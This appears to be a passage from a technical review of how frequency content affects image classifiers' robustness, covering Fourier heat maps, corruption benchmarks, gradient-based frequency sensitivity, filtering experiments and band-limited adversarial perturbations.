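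Averaged over severities, the fog-noise network classified 75.5% of foggy images correctly. The networks trained with Gaussian noise (71.9%) and adversarially (72.6%) did slightly worse, and the naturally trained network did much better (90.0%). Matching the noise's frequencies to those of fog may have reduced the harm compared with white noise, but the two noises also differed in strength.

Yin and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, an asymmetry they saw in their filtering experiments. This would explain why training on low-frequency noise lowers accuracy, and the network was already 5 points behind at the mildest level of fog. It doesn't explain why the network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less robust to fog.

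### What the spectrum leaves out

A corruption's average spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not its phase. The phases determine whether waves of different frequencies line up to form an edge or a patch. Each wave in fog noise is drawn independently, so the noise lacks the spatial structure that depends on this alignment.

The spectrum also omits the relation between the damage and the picture. Reduced contrast shows this most clearly. If it halves every pixel's distance from the average brightness μ, the damage is

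$$C(X)-X=-\tfrac{1}{2}(X-\mu)$$

which is a faint negative of the picture itself. Every wave in the damage is exactly out of step with the same wave in the picture and cancels half of it, leaving a quarter of the energy. Independent noise with the same spectrum sometimes strengthens a wave and sometimes weakens it. On average the energies add, and the noisy picture has 1.25 times the original energy at each frequency. The two corruptions have identical spectra, but one fades the picture and the other covers it with unrelated blotches.

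Fog adds a pale veil to a picture and also fades whatever is behind it. Training on fog noise exposes a network to blotches unrelated to the picture, but not to faded pictures. The network may also come to depend more on fine detail, which real fog makes fainter. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the heat map improved while accuracy got worse, since the waves used to make the map are, like fog noise, unrelated to the picture.

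Training on other corruptions also does little to improve accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the available corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 68% to 93% on shot noise and from 82% to 90% on contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

### AutoAugment and mean corruption error

AutoAugment did much better on fog without adding any noise. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast adjustments, which would have overlapped with the test, and it still reached 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast. It was more accurate than natural training on every corruption except pixelation.

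They summarised the results with the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich had introduced. For each corruption, the tester adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides the total by that of a baseline network, here the naturally trained one. The mCE is the average of these ratios:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

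E is the error rate of the network f or the baseline f₀ on corruption k at severity s, and K is the number of corruptions. On the usual scale, the baseline scores 100 and lower is better. AutoAugment scored 64, Gaussian augmentation 98 and adversarial training 108.

The last two scores look poor even though both methods raised average accuracy, because the mCE gives heavy weight to corruptions on which the baseline makes few errors. Gaussian augmentation cut the error on shot noise from 32% to 8%, a ratio of 0.24, but raised the error on fog from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8. The loss on fog outweighs the gains on two corruptions like shot noise. Whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions therefore depends on which average is used. The low-pass filter scored 89, better than either method.

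Of the three ImageNet networks that Yin and colleagues mapped, the one trained with AutoAugment had the largest region of low error around the centre of its heat map. It was also the most accurate under fog and reduced contrast. But it was not better at every frequency, and Yin and colleagues expected benchmarks to need new corruptions as training methods created new weaknesses.

Frequency does not explain some of AutoAugment's other gains well. On CIFAR-10-C, AutoAugment raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54% to 86%, slightly above the 83% for Gaussian augmentation. Mintun and colleagues point out that solarising, one of AutoAugment's transformations, inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does.

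They turned this observation into a rival account, in which an augmentation helps with corruptions that have a similar effect on a trained network's features. They ran augmented and corrupted images through a network and recorded how each transformation shifted the values in its last hidden layer. They measured dissimilarity as the distance between a corruption's average shift and the closest of 100,000 augmentation samples. Over 512 combinations of nine simple transformations, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It worked badly for brightness, and it didn't predict AutoAugment's performance on fog, which seems to be a difficult case for both accounts.

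### Tests over many models

Mintun and colleagues also built a benchmark of ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, including single-frequency noise, which is similar to a heat-map wave. They tested a baseline network and seven augmentation methods on both benchmarks. The rank correlation between error on single-frequency noise and average error on ImageNet-C, calculated from their results, is 0.98. This is encouraging for heat maps, but it is based on only eight networks, several of which had different training settings. Patch Gaussian was a partial exception, cutting average error on ImageNet-C from 58% to 49% but error on single-frequency noise only from 79% to 77%.

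Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They took three architectures for CIFAR-10, removed different shares of the weights by several methods, and trained with no augmentation, Gaussian noise or AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image. Accuracy on a corruption was higher when the training images and the corrupted images had more similar spectra. Part of this result is trivial, because the clearest case is training and testing on Gaussian noise. The fog-noise experiment also shows that a close match can fail to improve accuracy.

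They also asked which properties of a network predict its accuracy on altered images. In one test, they kept a photograph's Fourier phases and replaced its amplitudes with those of another photograph over 100 steps. People can still recognise the first photograph at the end. They recorded how erratically the network's predictions changed along the way and when the predicted label first switched.

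For CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images, these two numbers often explained at least 90% of the variation in accuracy on a given set of altered images. But the 33 CLIP models were blends of three pairs of networks in different proportions, so any property that changes steadily with the proportion could also predict accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, the same measures did not explain most of the differences in accuracy under high-frequency corruptions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no single measure predicts robustness consistently.

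The tests also included natural changes, such as CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes. Its average spectrum differs from that of CIFAR-10 mainly at low frequencies. For low-frequency changes like this one, ordinary test accuracy often predicted a model's accuracy well, and measuring it requires no Fourier analysis.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass-filtered images divided by clean accuracy. This bias did not correlate meaningfully with average accuracy on corrupted and naturally difficult images. High-frequency bias, measured the same way with high-pass-filtered images, correlated positively with that average, although even the network with the strongest bias recognised only 9% of those filtered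 images.

That is an objection to the simple idea that attention to low frequencies makes a network robust, but a weaker one to Yin and colleagues' account, which predicts gains on noise and losses on fog that partly cancel in an average. Most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are high-frequency, though, so there should still be some net benefit. Gavrikov and Keuper did find a moderate positive correlation, with much scatter, among the networks without adversarial training. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites their study as evidence that several explanations based on network biases do not hold.

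Two papers from 2025 suggest that a preference for low frequencies has small effects that depend on the task. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) pushed a ResNet-18 towards low frequencies during training. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 0.3 points, mainly through gains on blur, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP networks to be more sensitive to low frequencies relative to high ones. Networks with a stronger preference for low frequencies were more accurate on some new kinds of images but less robust to direct adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper had found the opposite for attacks, so the effect probably depends on how a network acquires the preference.

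Frequency therefore still predicts that training on small, noise-like disturbances will usually help with noise and hurt with fog and reduced contrast. It is a poor guide to a network's overall robustness or to the effect of a new augmentation. Researchers still use heat maps to compare networks. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that its method reduced the average damage from single waves on CIFAR-10 and improved accuracy on a hundred-class version of ImageNet-C. The two results come from different datasets, and the paper leaves a Fourier analysis of the larger images to future work.

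## Checks by other measurements, datasets and architectures

A map made with one large wave size on CIFAR-10 could reflect the wave and the dataset as much as the training method. Other groups have checked the pattern by measuring gradients, mapping other datasets, and removing frequencies from images instead of adding them.

### The input gradient in Fourier coordinates

Krishnamachari and colleagues start from the input gradient, which is how fast a network's loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. They turn it into a measure of frequency with a short piece of algebra they call the "basis trick".

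Let g be the gradient and δ a small change to the pixels. Let F be the Fourier transform, divided by N for an N-by-N image so that it preserves length. Such a transform is called unitary, and its inverse is its conjugate transpose F\*. If δ̂ = Fδ lists the Fourier coefficients of the change, then δ = F\*δ̂, and to first order

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\langle g,\delta\rangle=\langle g,F^{*}\hat\delta\rangle=\langle Fg,\hat\delta\rangle$$

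where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". The last expression multiplies the change in each Fourier coefficient by the matching entry of Fg. So Fg is the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients, and nobody needs to rebuild the network to accept coefficients as input.

Now let the change be a heat-map wave with sign r, norm v and phase φ, added to one colour channel. For nearly all waves, the formula becomes

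$$\Delta L\approx r\,v\,\sqrt{2}\;|G_{ij}|\cos(\varphi+\psi_{ij})$$

where |G| and ψ are the amplitude and angle of Fg at frequency (i,j). Averaged over all positions of the crests, the squared change in the loss is v²|G|². The power |G|² therefore predicts how strongly a small wave disturbs the loss.

To summarise the whole grid, Krishnamachari and colleagues:

1. average the gradient over the three colour channels, transform it and square the amplitudes;
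2. group the results into rings by their distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number;
3. divide each ring's power by the total, leaving out the zero-frequency term;
4. average these shares over 1,000 validation images.

They call the resulting list of shares the network's Fourier-sensitivity.

A heat map at a norm of 4 can differ from this measure because the gradient gives only the slope at the clean photograph, and a large wave moves the image far enough for the slope to change. The wave's sign is also random, and the first-order changes for r = +1 and r = −1 cancel, so the average rise in the loss depends on the curvature along the wave, ½v²UᵀHU, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient can also be almost zero because the network is very confident about a picture, even though a large wave would still change the label.

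Colour is another difference. Averaging the gradient over channels matches a test with grey stripes, such as Tsuzuku and Sato's, but Yin and colleagues usually use coloured waves. If a network responds to green-magenta stripes but not to grey ones, the response will appear in its heat map but not in the averaged gradient.

### Where the gradients peak

The gradients of a naturally trained ResNet-50 peak at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, low frequencies on SVHN's house numbers and middle frequencies on ImageNet, where the sensitive range is wide. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the gradients peak at low frequencies on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. Gaussian augmentation moves the gradients only slightly towards low frequencies.

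This result agrees with the CIFAR-10 maps of Yin and colleagues on natural and adversarial training, but it shows a difference between adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation, which looked alike in those maps. Noise strength probably doesn't explain the difference, since Krishnamachari and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training. Gaussian augmentation may instead shrink the gradient at all frequencies, which would reduce errors under high-frequency waves but leave each frequency's share of the gradient about the same.

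The training images also affect where the peak falls. Training on CIFAR-10 images with severe noise, blur, pixelation or JPEG compression made networks more sensitive to low frequencies, as expected if fine detail had become less informative. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which gives photographs the texture of paintings and so leaves shape as the more reliable clue, had the same effect.

Most convolutional networks naturally trained on ImageNet had similar sensitivity curves. ResNet-18, MixNet and Big Transfer were sensitive across the spectrum, though less so at the high end, but InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies. A vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

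Architecture alone may not explain these differences, because the networks came ready-made from a public library, and such networks often differ in their training data and settings. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that transformers from the CLIP family lost more accuracy under Gaussian noise than other transformers of the same design. The paper traces this to a small setting, the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network.

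Krishnamachari and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained four convolutional architectures themselves and tested them on images with every frequency above 5 cycles removed. The naturally trained networks classified between 16% and 24% of these images correctly, and the adversarially trained ones between 63% and 68%. Accuracy on these images depended far more on the training method than on which of the four architectures was used.

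### What shares and rings leave out

Fourier-sensitivity gives the share of gradient power at each frequency, so it does not measure a network's total vulnerability. For example, a naturally trained network might have a total gradient power of 100, with 20% at low frequencies, and an adversarially trained network a total of 1, with 80% at low frequencies. The second network has a clear low-frequency peak, but its low-frequency power is only 0.8, against 20 for the first, so a small low-frequency wave would disturb it much less. The low-frequency peak after adversarial training is therefore compatible with either more or less fragility at low frequencies.

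The rings create a different problem because the outer ones contain more coefficients. On a 32-by-32 grid, the first ring has 8 and the tenth has about 63. If a gradient had equal power in every coefficient, nearly two thirds of the total power would fall in the high band because that band contains nearly two thirds of the coefficients. The curve would peak at around 16 cycles even though the network was equally sensitive to every frequency.

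The high-frequency peak on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect this geometry. However, Krishnamachari and colleagues' heat map, which counts each wave separately, provides independent evidence for the peak. On that map, the naturally trained network made the most errors under middle and high frequencies. Their SVHN map also agrees with the gradients, with most errors at low to middle frequencies.

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because a middle peak in the ring curve can occur even in a network whose most damaging small waves are at the lowest frequencies. If the power per coefficient fell with frequency k in proportion to e^(−k/50), the ring totals would still peak at 50 cycles, in the middle band of a 224-pixel image, because outer rings contain more coefficients. The low peak after adversarial training is stronger evidence of a real bias toward low frequencies, since the inner rings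 have few coefficients to add to their totals.

### Penalising chosen frequencies

Fourier-sensitivity can also be part of the training. Krishnamachari and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss, a method they call Fourier-regularisation. To make a network sensitive mainly to low frequencies, they minimise

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

where P_k is the share of gradient power in ring k and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions penalise everything outside the middle or high band. An "all-frequency" version rewards an even spread over the rings inside the largest circle that fits in the spectrum. Each version needs an extra backward pass, because the penalty depends on a gradient and training must differentiate it again.

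They tested the result with single waves at norms of 3 and 4, using 1,024 test images for each wave. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all waves.

| Test images | Natural training | Low-frequency version | Middle-frequency version | All-frequency version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, clean | 96.4 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| SVHN, norm 3 | 81.9 | 92.1 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| SVHN, norm 4 | 77.4 | 91.0 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
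| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, norm 3 | 40.8 | 52.4 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-10, norm 4 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 76.2 | 62.5 | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100, norm 3 | 22.3 | 33.9 | 42.6 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-100, norm 4 | 14.9 | 30.0 | 37.3 | 14.6 |

Krishnamachari and colleagues did not include adversarial training or Gaussian augmentation in this test, so the table doesn't show how those methods rank. It does confirm how fragile naturally trained networks are. The CIFAR-10 network's error rates of 59% and 68% are within about a point of those Soklaski and colleagues measured at the same norms with a separately trained network.

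The table also shows a limit of the gradient measure. The low-frequency version on CIFAR-10 has little of its gradient power beyond about 5 cycles. If waves above that frequency did not affect its predictions, and it guessed at random under the 89 low-frequency waves, its average accuracy would be about 80%. At a norm of 4 it was 47.5%, so the network must have made many errors under middle- and high-frequency waves. The heat map still had its highest error rates at low frequencies. In this case the gradients correctly predicted the worst band but were a poor predictor of error rates in the other bands.

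On SVHN, the same penalty worked almost perfectly, but the other two versions made the network less robust to waves than natural training did. A penalty seems to work best when it steers a network towards frequencies that are already informative for the task. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.8% at λ = 0 to 87.1% at λ = 0.5.

Related methods change a different part of the network or pursue a different goal. Lukasik et al. (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, penalise frequencies in the convolutional filters and report better robustness to attacks and corruptions. This is less direct because later layers can undo the filters' effect. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* penalises high frequencies in the input gradient, much like the low-frequency version above. It reports more than double the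 accuracy under PGD attack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss on clean images. The doubled accuracy may still be low, since networks without adversarial training usually have low accuracy under attack.

### Maps for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, drew heat maps for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64 images in 200 classes. For each dataset they trained one ResNet-18 with standard training, one adversarially with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, and one on low-pass-filtered images.

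The naturally trained networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies on the two CIFAR sets, but on Tiny ImageNet, low-frequency waves caused far more errors than high-frequency ones. This fits Tsuzuku and Sato's observation that ImageNet networks tolerate the highest frequencies relatively well. The extreme sensitivity to fine stripes seen in the original CIFAR-10 map is apparently not a general property of natural training.

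Adversarial training reduced the error over most of the map on all three datasets, and the models remained sensitive mainly at low frequencies. This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training has this effect beyond CIFAR-10, although 64-pixel images are still small.

Huang and colleagues then tested the same networks on low-pass-filtered images, which keep only a central square of the spectrum. The table gives accuracy in per cent for squares a quarter and half as wide as the full spectrum, for unfiltered images, and for unfiltered images under a 20-step PGD attack.

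| Dataset and training | Quarter width | Half width | No filter | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 17.9 | 46.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass images | 45.3 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 57.8 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-100, natural | 7.5 | 45.5 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, low-pass images | 22.3 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 33.9 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
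| Tiny ImageNet, natural | 3.0 | 18.4 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, low-pass images | 5.0 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 15.0 | 32.2 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

With the half-width filter, the adversarially trained network kept 96% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100, but only 69% on Tiny ImageNet, so it evidently still uses a fair amount of finer detail on larger images. The networks trained on low-pass images also relied on low frequencies, but PGD attacks defeated them completely, so relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust to attack.

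### Tolerating noise and using content

The naturally trained Tiny ImageNet network was relatively tolerant of high-frequency waves, but it lost more than two thirds of its accuracy when the filter removed high-frequency content. These results are compatible, because adding a wave and removing one are different tests. A linear classifier with weights w makes the difference explicit. Adding a wave U of norm v changes its score by v(w·U), apart from the sign, while removing the picture's own component along U changes it by

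$$\Delta s_{\text{remove}}=-(X\cdot U)(w\cdot U)$$

The change in score from adding a test wave depends on the network's weights and the size of the wave, while the change from removing the picture's own wave depends on the weights and how much of that wave the picture contains. Because a photograph's own high-frequency waves are faint, adding a high-frequency test wave changes the score much more than removing the photograph's own wave. A network can therefore be very sensitive to high-frequency noise while gaining little from high-frequency content, or depend heavily on low-frequency content that a test wave barely disturbs.

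Removing a frequency band also produces images unlike a naturally trained network's training images, so the drop in accuracy overstates how much essential information the band held. At half width on CIFAR-10, the naturally trained network scored 46.7% on filtered images, while a network trained on filtered images scored 91.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived the filter, but the naturally trained network couldn't use it in that form.

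Krishnamachari and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with high frequencies removed. When they removed all frequencies above 5 cycles, the network trained with Gaussian noise scored 19.5%, close to the naturally trained network's 18.6%, while the adversarially trained network scored 67.5%. With a milder filter at 11 cycles, the noise-trained network scored 84.4% and the naturally trained one 78.1%. Yin and colleagues had argued that both Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training make a network rely more on low frequencies. The filtering results support this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With moderate Gaussian noise, the network seems to have learned to tolerate high-frequency noise while still depending on much of the high-frequency content.

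The middle-frequency version of Fourier-regularisation also shows that a model's gradient sensitivity to certain frequencies can differ from its reliance on them. The penalty discourages sensitivity to frequencies below about 5 cycles, but the model trained with it still scored 46.2% on images containing only those frequencies, far above the naturally trained model.

### Removing one ring at a time

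A low-pass filter removes everything above its cut-off, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which of the missing frequencies mattered. Abello and colleagues removed one ring of frequencies at a time from the test pictures and measured the fall in accuracy. They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for two sets of 160-pixel pictures, one of animals from ImageNet and one of faces. They kept the zero-frequency term throughout, because removing it distorts the whole picture.

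On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth rings from the centre mattered most, and on SVHN the second and third. On the animal and face images, the inner rings were generally more important. Changing the depth of the network made little difference. The gradient peaks put SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the same order, which is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. Abello and colleagues left adversarial training for future work, so their results don't show whether it changes which frequencies a network relies on.

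They set the widths of the rings so that each would hold the same amount of "energy", which they define as the magnitude of a coefficient, not its square. For images that follow the 1/f rule, equal sums of magnitudes give rings of roughly equal width, and the outer rings contain much less energy as measured by squared magnitude. This probably explains why removing the outer rings distorted the large images so little.

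They divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared distortion and found the highest ratios at middle and high frequencies on every dataset, which they took as some evidence of a "mid-frequency" bias. But if accuracy falls in proportion to the amplitude removed, dividing by the squared amplitude gives faint components higher ratios. Even a network equally sensitive to every wave would then show high ratios at high frequencies. The undivided falls in accuracy are easier to interpret.

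### Learning which frequencies a network needs

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, let an optimiser choose the frequencies. They froze a trained network and put a mask M in front of it, a grid of numbers that multiply the picture's Fourier coefficients. They then searched for a mask that was as sparse as possible but left the network's loss unchanged:

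$$\min_M\sum_x e^{\left[L(\bar x)-L(x)\right]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1,\qquad \bar x=F^{-1}(M\odot Fx)$$

The first term grows quickly if the masked picture x̄ gives a different loss from the original x. The second adds up the sizes of the mask's entries, which pushes unnecessary entries towards zero.

The networks were VGG11s trained on greyscale pictures from five ImageNet classes. The mask for adversarial training gave more weight to low frequencies than the mask for natural training did, and the shift was larger in some directions than in others. A heat map could reveal these directional differences, which a ring average hides.

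Training with ordinary augmentations also shifted the masks' weight. Random resizing shifted it towards low frequencies, rotation towards high ones, and translation had mixed effects. A preference for low frequencies is therefore not unique to adversarial training, but not all augmentations produce it.

A mask identifies one set of frequencies that is sufficient for the network, but other sets may also be sufficient. If low and middle frequencies carry the same clue, the sparsity term could discard either. The evidence on adversarial training also comes from a single small network and 1,934 validation images, so it is best treated as support for the larger studies.

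Masks fitted to a single picture are harder to interpret. They kept only a few frequencies and preserved the network's prediction, although people could not recognise what was left. When Karantzas and colleagues kept the other frequencies instead, people could still recognise the pictures, but the network's performance fell by about 45%. The network may rely on patterns people don't notice, or the mask itself may have encoded the class, since the optimiser had thousands of free values to fit one answer. The same masks restored correct predictions on adversarially altered copies of the pictures, which fits either interpretation.

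### Adversarially trained networks on full-size ImageNet pictures

For 224-pixel images, the evidence on adversarial training comes from gradients, filters and corruptions. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the low-frequency gradient peak in several architectures trained with an l2 limit of 3, but their heat maps cover only CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Further tests used a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The low-pass filters keep frequencies up to 37 or 20 cycles, and the corruptions are at the second of five severity levels.

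| Training | Clean | Up to 37 cycles | Up to 20 cycles | Fog | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.6 | 77.2 | 54.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 | 79.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 74.6 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 81.4 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 75.8 | 54.3 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 79.0 |
| Low-frequency version | 84.4 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 80.5 |

In large pictures, filtering affected the adversarially and naturally trained networks almost equally. With only the lowest 20 cycles left, they kept 66% and 64% of their clean accuracy, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the difference had been very large. Either adversarial training adds little reliance on low frequencies in large pictures, or naturally trained networks already rely on them more in large pictures than in small ones. The second explanation fits Abello and colleagues' finding that lower rings mattered more for animals and faces.

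Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 31 points under fog and 22 under reduced contrast, but by only about 3 on clean pictures. Its weakness under these corruptions is clearly real at this image size, but does not extend to every low-frequency change, since a shift in brightness did almost no harm. The low-frequency version of Fourier-regularisation moved the gradients towards low frequencies without making the network much worse under fog, which also casts doubt on a simple frequency explanation. Much of the loss may come from something else about adversarial training, perhaps that it makes the network respond less to faint patterns of any kind.

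### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

All the networks above are small by current standards. A short search found no Fourier heat maps published in 2025 or 2026 for large pretrained vision models, such as CLIP or the released version of DINOv2, a transformer Meta trained on unlabelled photographs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the nearest result in *FastDINOv2*. They trained small transformers with the DINOv2 method on 50,000 pictures from a hundred ImageNet classes. Their faster recipe uses half-resolution pictures for the first three quarters of training, then switches to full resolution and adds noise to random patches. They compared the standard and faster versions using heat maps computed from five pictures per class, or 500 in all, so each cell has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points.

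The faster recipe greatly reduced errors near the centre of the map and lowered them in much of the middle and high range, but raised them in a band between middle and high frequencies. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 78.4% and 78.6%, so it can't explain the differences. Accuracy rose from 32% to 58% under Gaussian noise and from 47.1% to 47.9% under fog. As with Patch Gaussian, adding noise to part of the picture greatly improved accuracy under noise without the usual loss on fog.

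Zhang and colleagues also tested the low-resolution stage without the noise. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast corruption and fell from 32.1% to 29.6% on Gaussian noise. They infer that the network had come to rely more on high-frequency features. But they treat tolerance of low-frequency corruption as evidence of reliance on high frequencies, and the filtering experiments show that this is unsafe. The network may instead have learned the low frequencies better.

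Studies of larger models use other tests. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far nine corruptions, including fog, blur and noise, move the internal representations of CLIP and DINOv2, but each corruption mixes many frequencies. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) fits a Fourier filter to a large frozen CLIP model to make its errors resemble people's, so the filter doesn't identify the frequencies the model needs for accuracy.

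Two studies of models that answer questions about pictures come closer to a frequency test. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) adds low-pass, high-pass or unfiltered noise and measures how often the answer changes. Answers changed about 50% of the time with all three kinds, which is evidence against a weakness confined to low frequencies. But with so many answers changing in every case, the test may not be sensitive enough to detect moderate differences between frequency bands.

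In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed eight openly available models faint noise from one frequency band at a time and asked whether they could see a pattern. They recorded the contrast at which each model answered "yes" half the time. Some models detected middle frequencies best, while others had flatter curves or curves that only rose or fell. The results also changed with the wording of the question, a source of error that a classifier's heat map doesn't have. The researchers report that these curves predict accuracy on frequency-filtered pictures, but detecting a faint pattern on a blank background is a different task from recognising an object with a pattern over it.

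## Worst-case perturbations confined to one frequency band

A network can have a low error rate in some region of its heat map and still be easy to attack with the same frequencies. Each error rate in the map is measured with one fixed wave, whereas an adversary can add hundreds at once and choose the strength, position and sign of each to suit the picture. A high error rate does show that the network is vulnerable, because an adversary with the same size limit could use that same wave and cause at least as many errors.

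### How weak waves add up

The size of this gap is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with weights w, whose score a single wave U of norm v changes by ±v(w·U). An adversary who must stay within a band B of frequencies, with the same total norm, does best by copying the part of w that lies in the band, written P_B w, and scaling it to norm v. The largest possible change in the score is

$$\max_{\delta\in B,\ \|\delta\|\le v} w\cdot\delta \;=\; v\,\|P_B w\| \;=\; v\sqrt{\sum_{k\in B}(w\cdot U_k)^2}$$

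where the sum runs over all the independent waves in the band. Suppose the images are 32-by-32 and greyscale, w has a component of 0.02 along every wave, and a picture of a frog has a score of 0.6, where anything above zero means "frog". A single wave of norm 4 moves the score by only 0.08, so the classifier gets the frog right in every cell of the map. The high band under the thirds scheme of Krishnamachari and colleagues contains 667 independent waves. Together, at the same total norm, they can move the score by 4 × 0.02 × √667, or about 2.1. A norm of 1.2 is enough to turn the frog into a truck.

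The table shows the same calculation for the other bands. The last two columns give each band's share of the energy in a disturbance with a flat spectrum and in a photograph that follows the 1/f rule, excluding the zero-frequency term.

| Band | Independent waves | Effect of the best combination, relative to one wave | Energy share, flat spectrum | Energy share, 1/f photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
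| Low | 89 | 9 times | 9% | 63% |
| Middle | 268 | 16 times | 26% | 21% |
| High | 667 | 26 times | 65% | 16% |

The heat map most understates the damage an adversary can do in the high-frequency band, because that band has the most waves to combine. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation also make the CIFAR-10 maps look safest in this band.

In a deep network, the input gradient plays the role of w for small changes, and it differs from image to image. The adversary gains another advantage by computing a new pattern for each image, whereas in the linear example the same pattern is worst for every image.

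### The spectrum of an unrestricted attack

Yin and colleagues examined which frequencies an adversary uses when it can perturb any of them. They ran PGD on every test image, kept the successful attacks and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the perturbations. The average amplitude was roughly uniform across the spectrum for the naturally trained network, but for the adversarially trained one it was concentrated at low frequencies, much as it is in photographs.

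As with pixel noise, a flat spectrum is still high-frequency relative to natural images. About 65% of its energy is in the high band, compared with 16% for a photograph with a 1/f spectrum.

Part of the flatness may come from the attack. Under an l-infinity limit, PGD takes fixed-size steps using only the signs of the gradient, and taking the signs of a smooth wave puts about 19% of the energy at three, five and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the adversary builds them, and that this has led to many false claims about detecting them. The contrast between the two networks is more reliable than either spectrum alone, since using only signs would flatten both.

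Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast on CIFAR-10 in 2025. Attacks on a standard network mainly added high-frequency energy to the images, while attacks on an adversarially trained network added less high-frequency energy and more energy at low and middle frequencies.

### Why removing high frequencies is not a defence

Yin and colleagues count JPEG compression among the failed defences against adversarial perturbations. Several research groups had proposed it to filter out high frequencies, where these perturbations may be strongest relative to the picture. But in Yin and colleagues' heat map for natural training, even single waves cause many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an adversary who searches among the frequencies that survive the filter should easily find a more damaging perturbation.

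The linear example suggests that a filter achieves little. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter for CIFAR-10 keeps 225 of the 1,024 cells. If w has equal components everywhere, the filter reduces the adversary's largest effect to √(225/1,024), or 47%, of what it was. The adversary can offset this completely by slightly more than doubling the norm of the perturbation. Retraining the network behind the filter could change these figures in either direction, because the network would learn new weights.

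Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend filtering. They made adversarial images for several convolutional networks, passed them through a low-pass filter and gradually widened the range of frequencies it let through. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero as higher frequencies were included. They conclude that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce a network's vulnerability.

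The experiment doesn't support that advice, because the adversary did not know about the filter. An adversary who knew would run the search through the filter, so the gradient would contain only frequencies that get past it. Even against this unprepared adversary, the network misclassified more than half of the images at the best setting.

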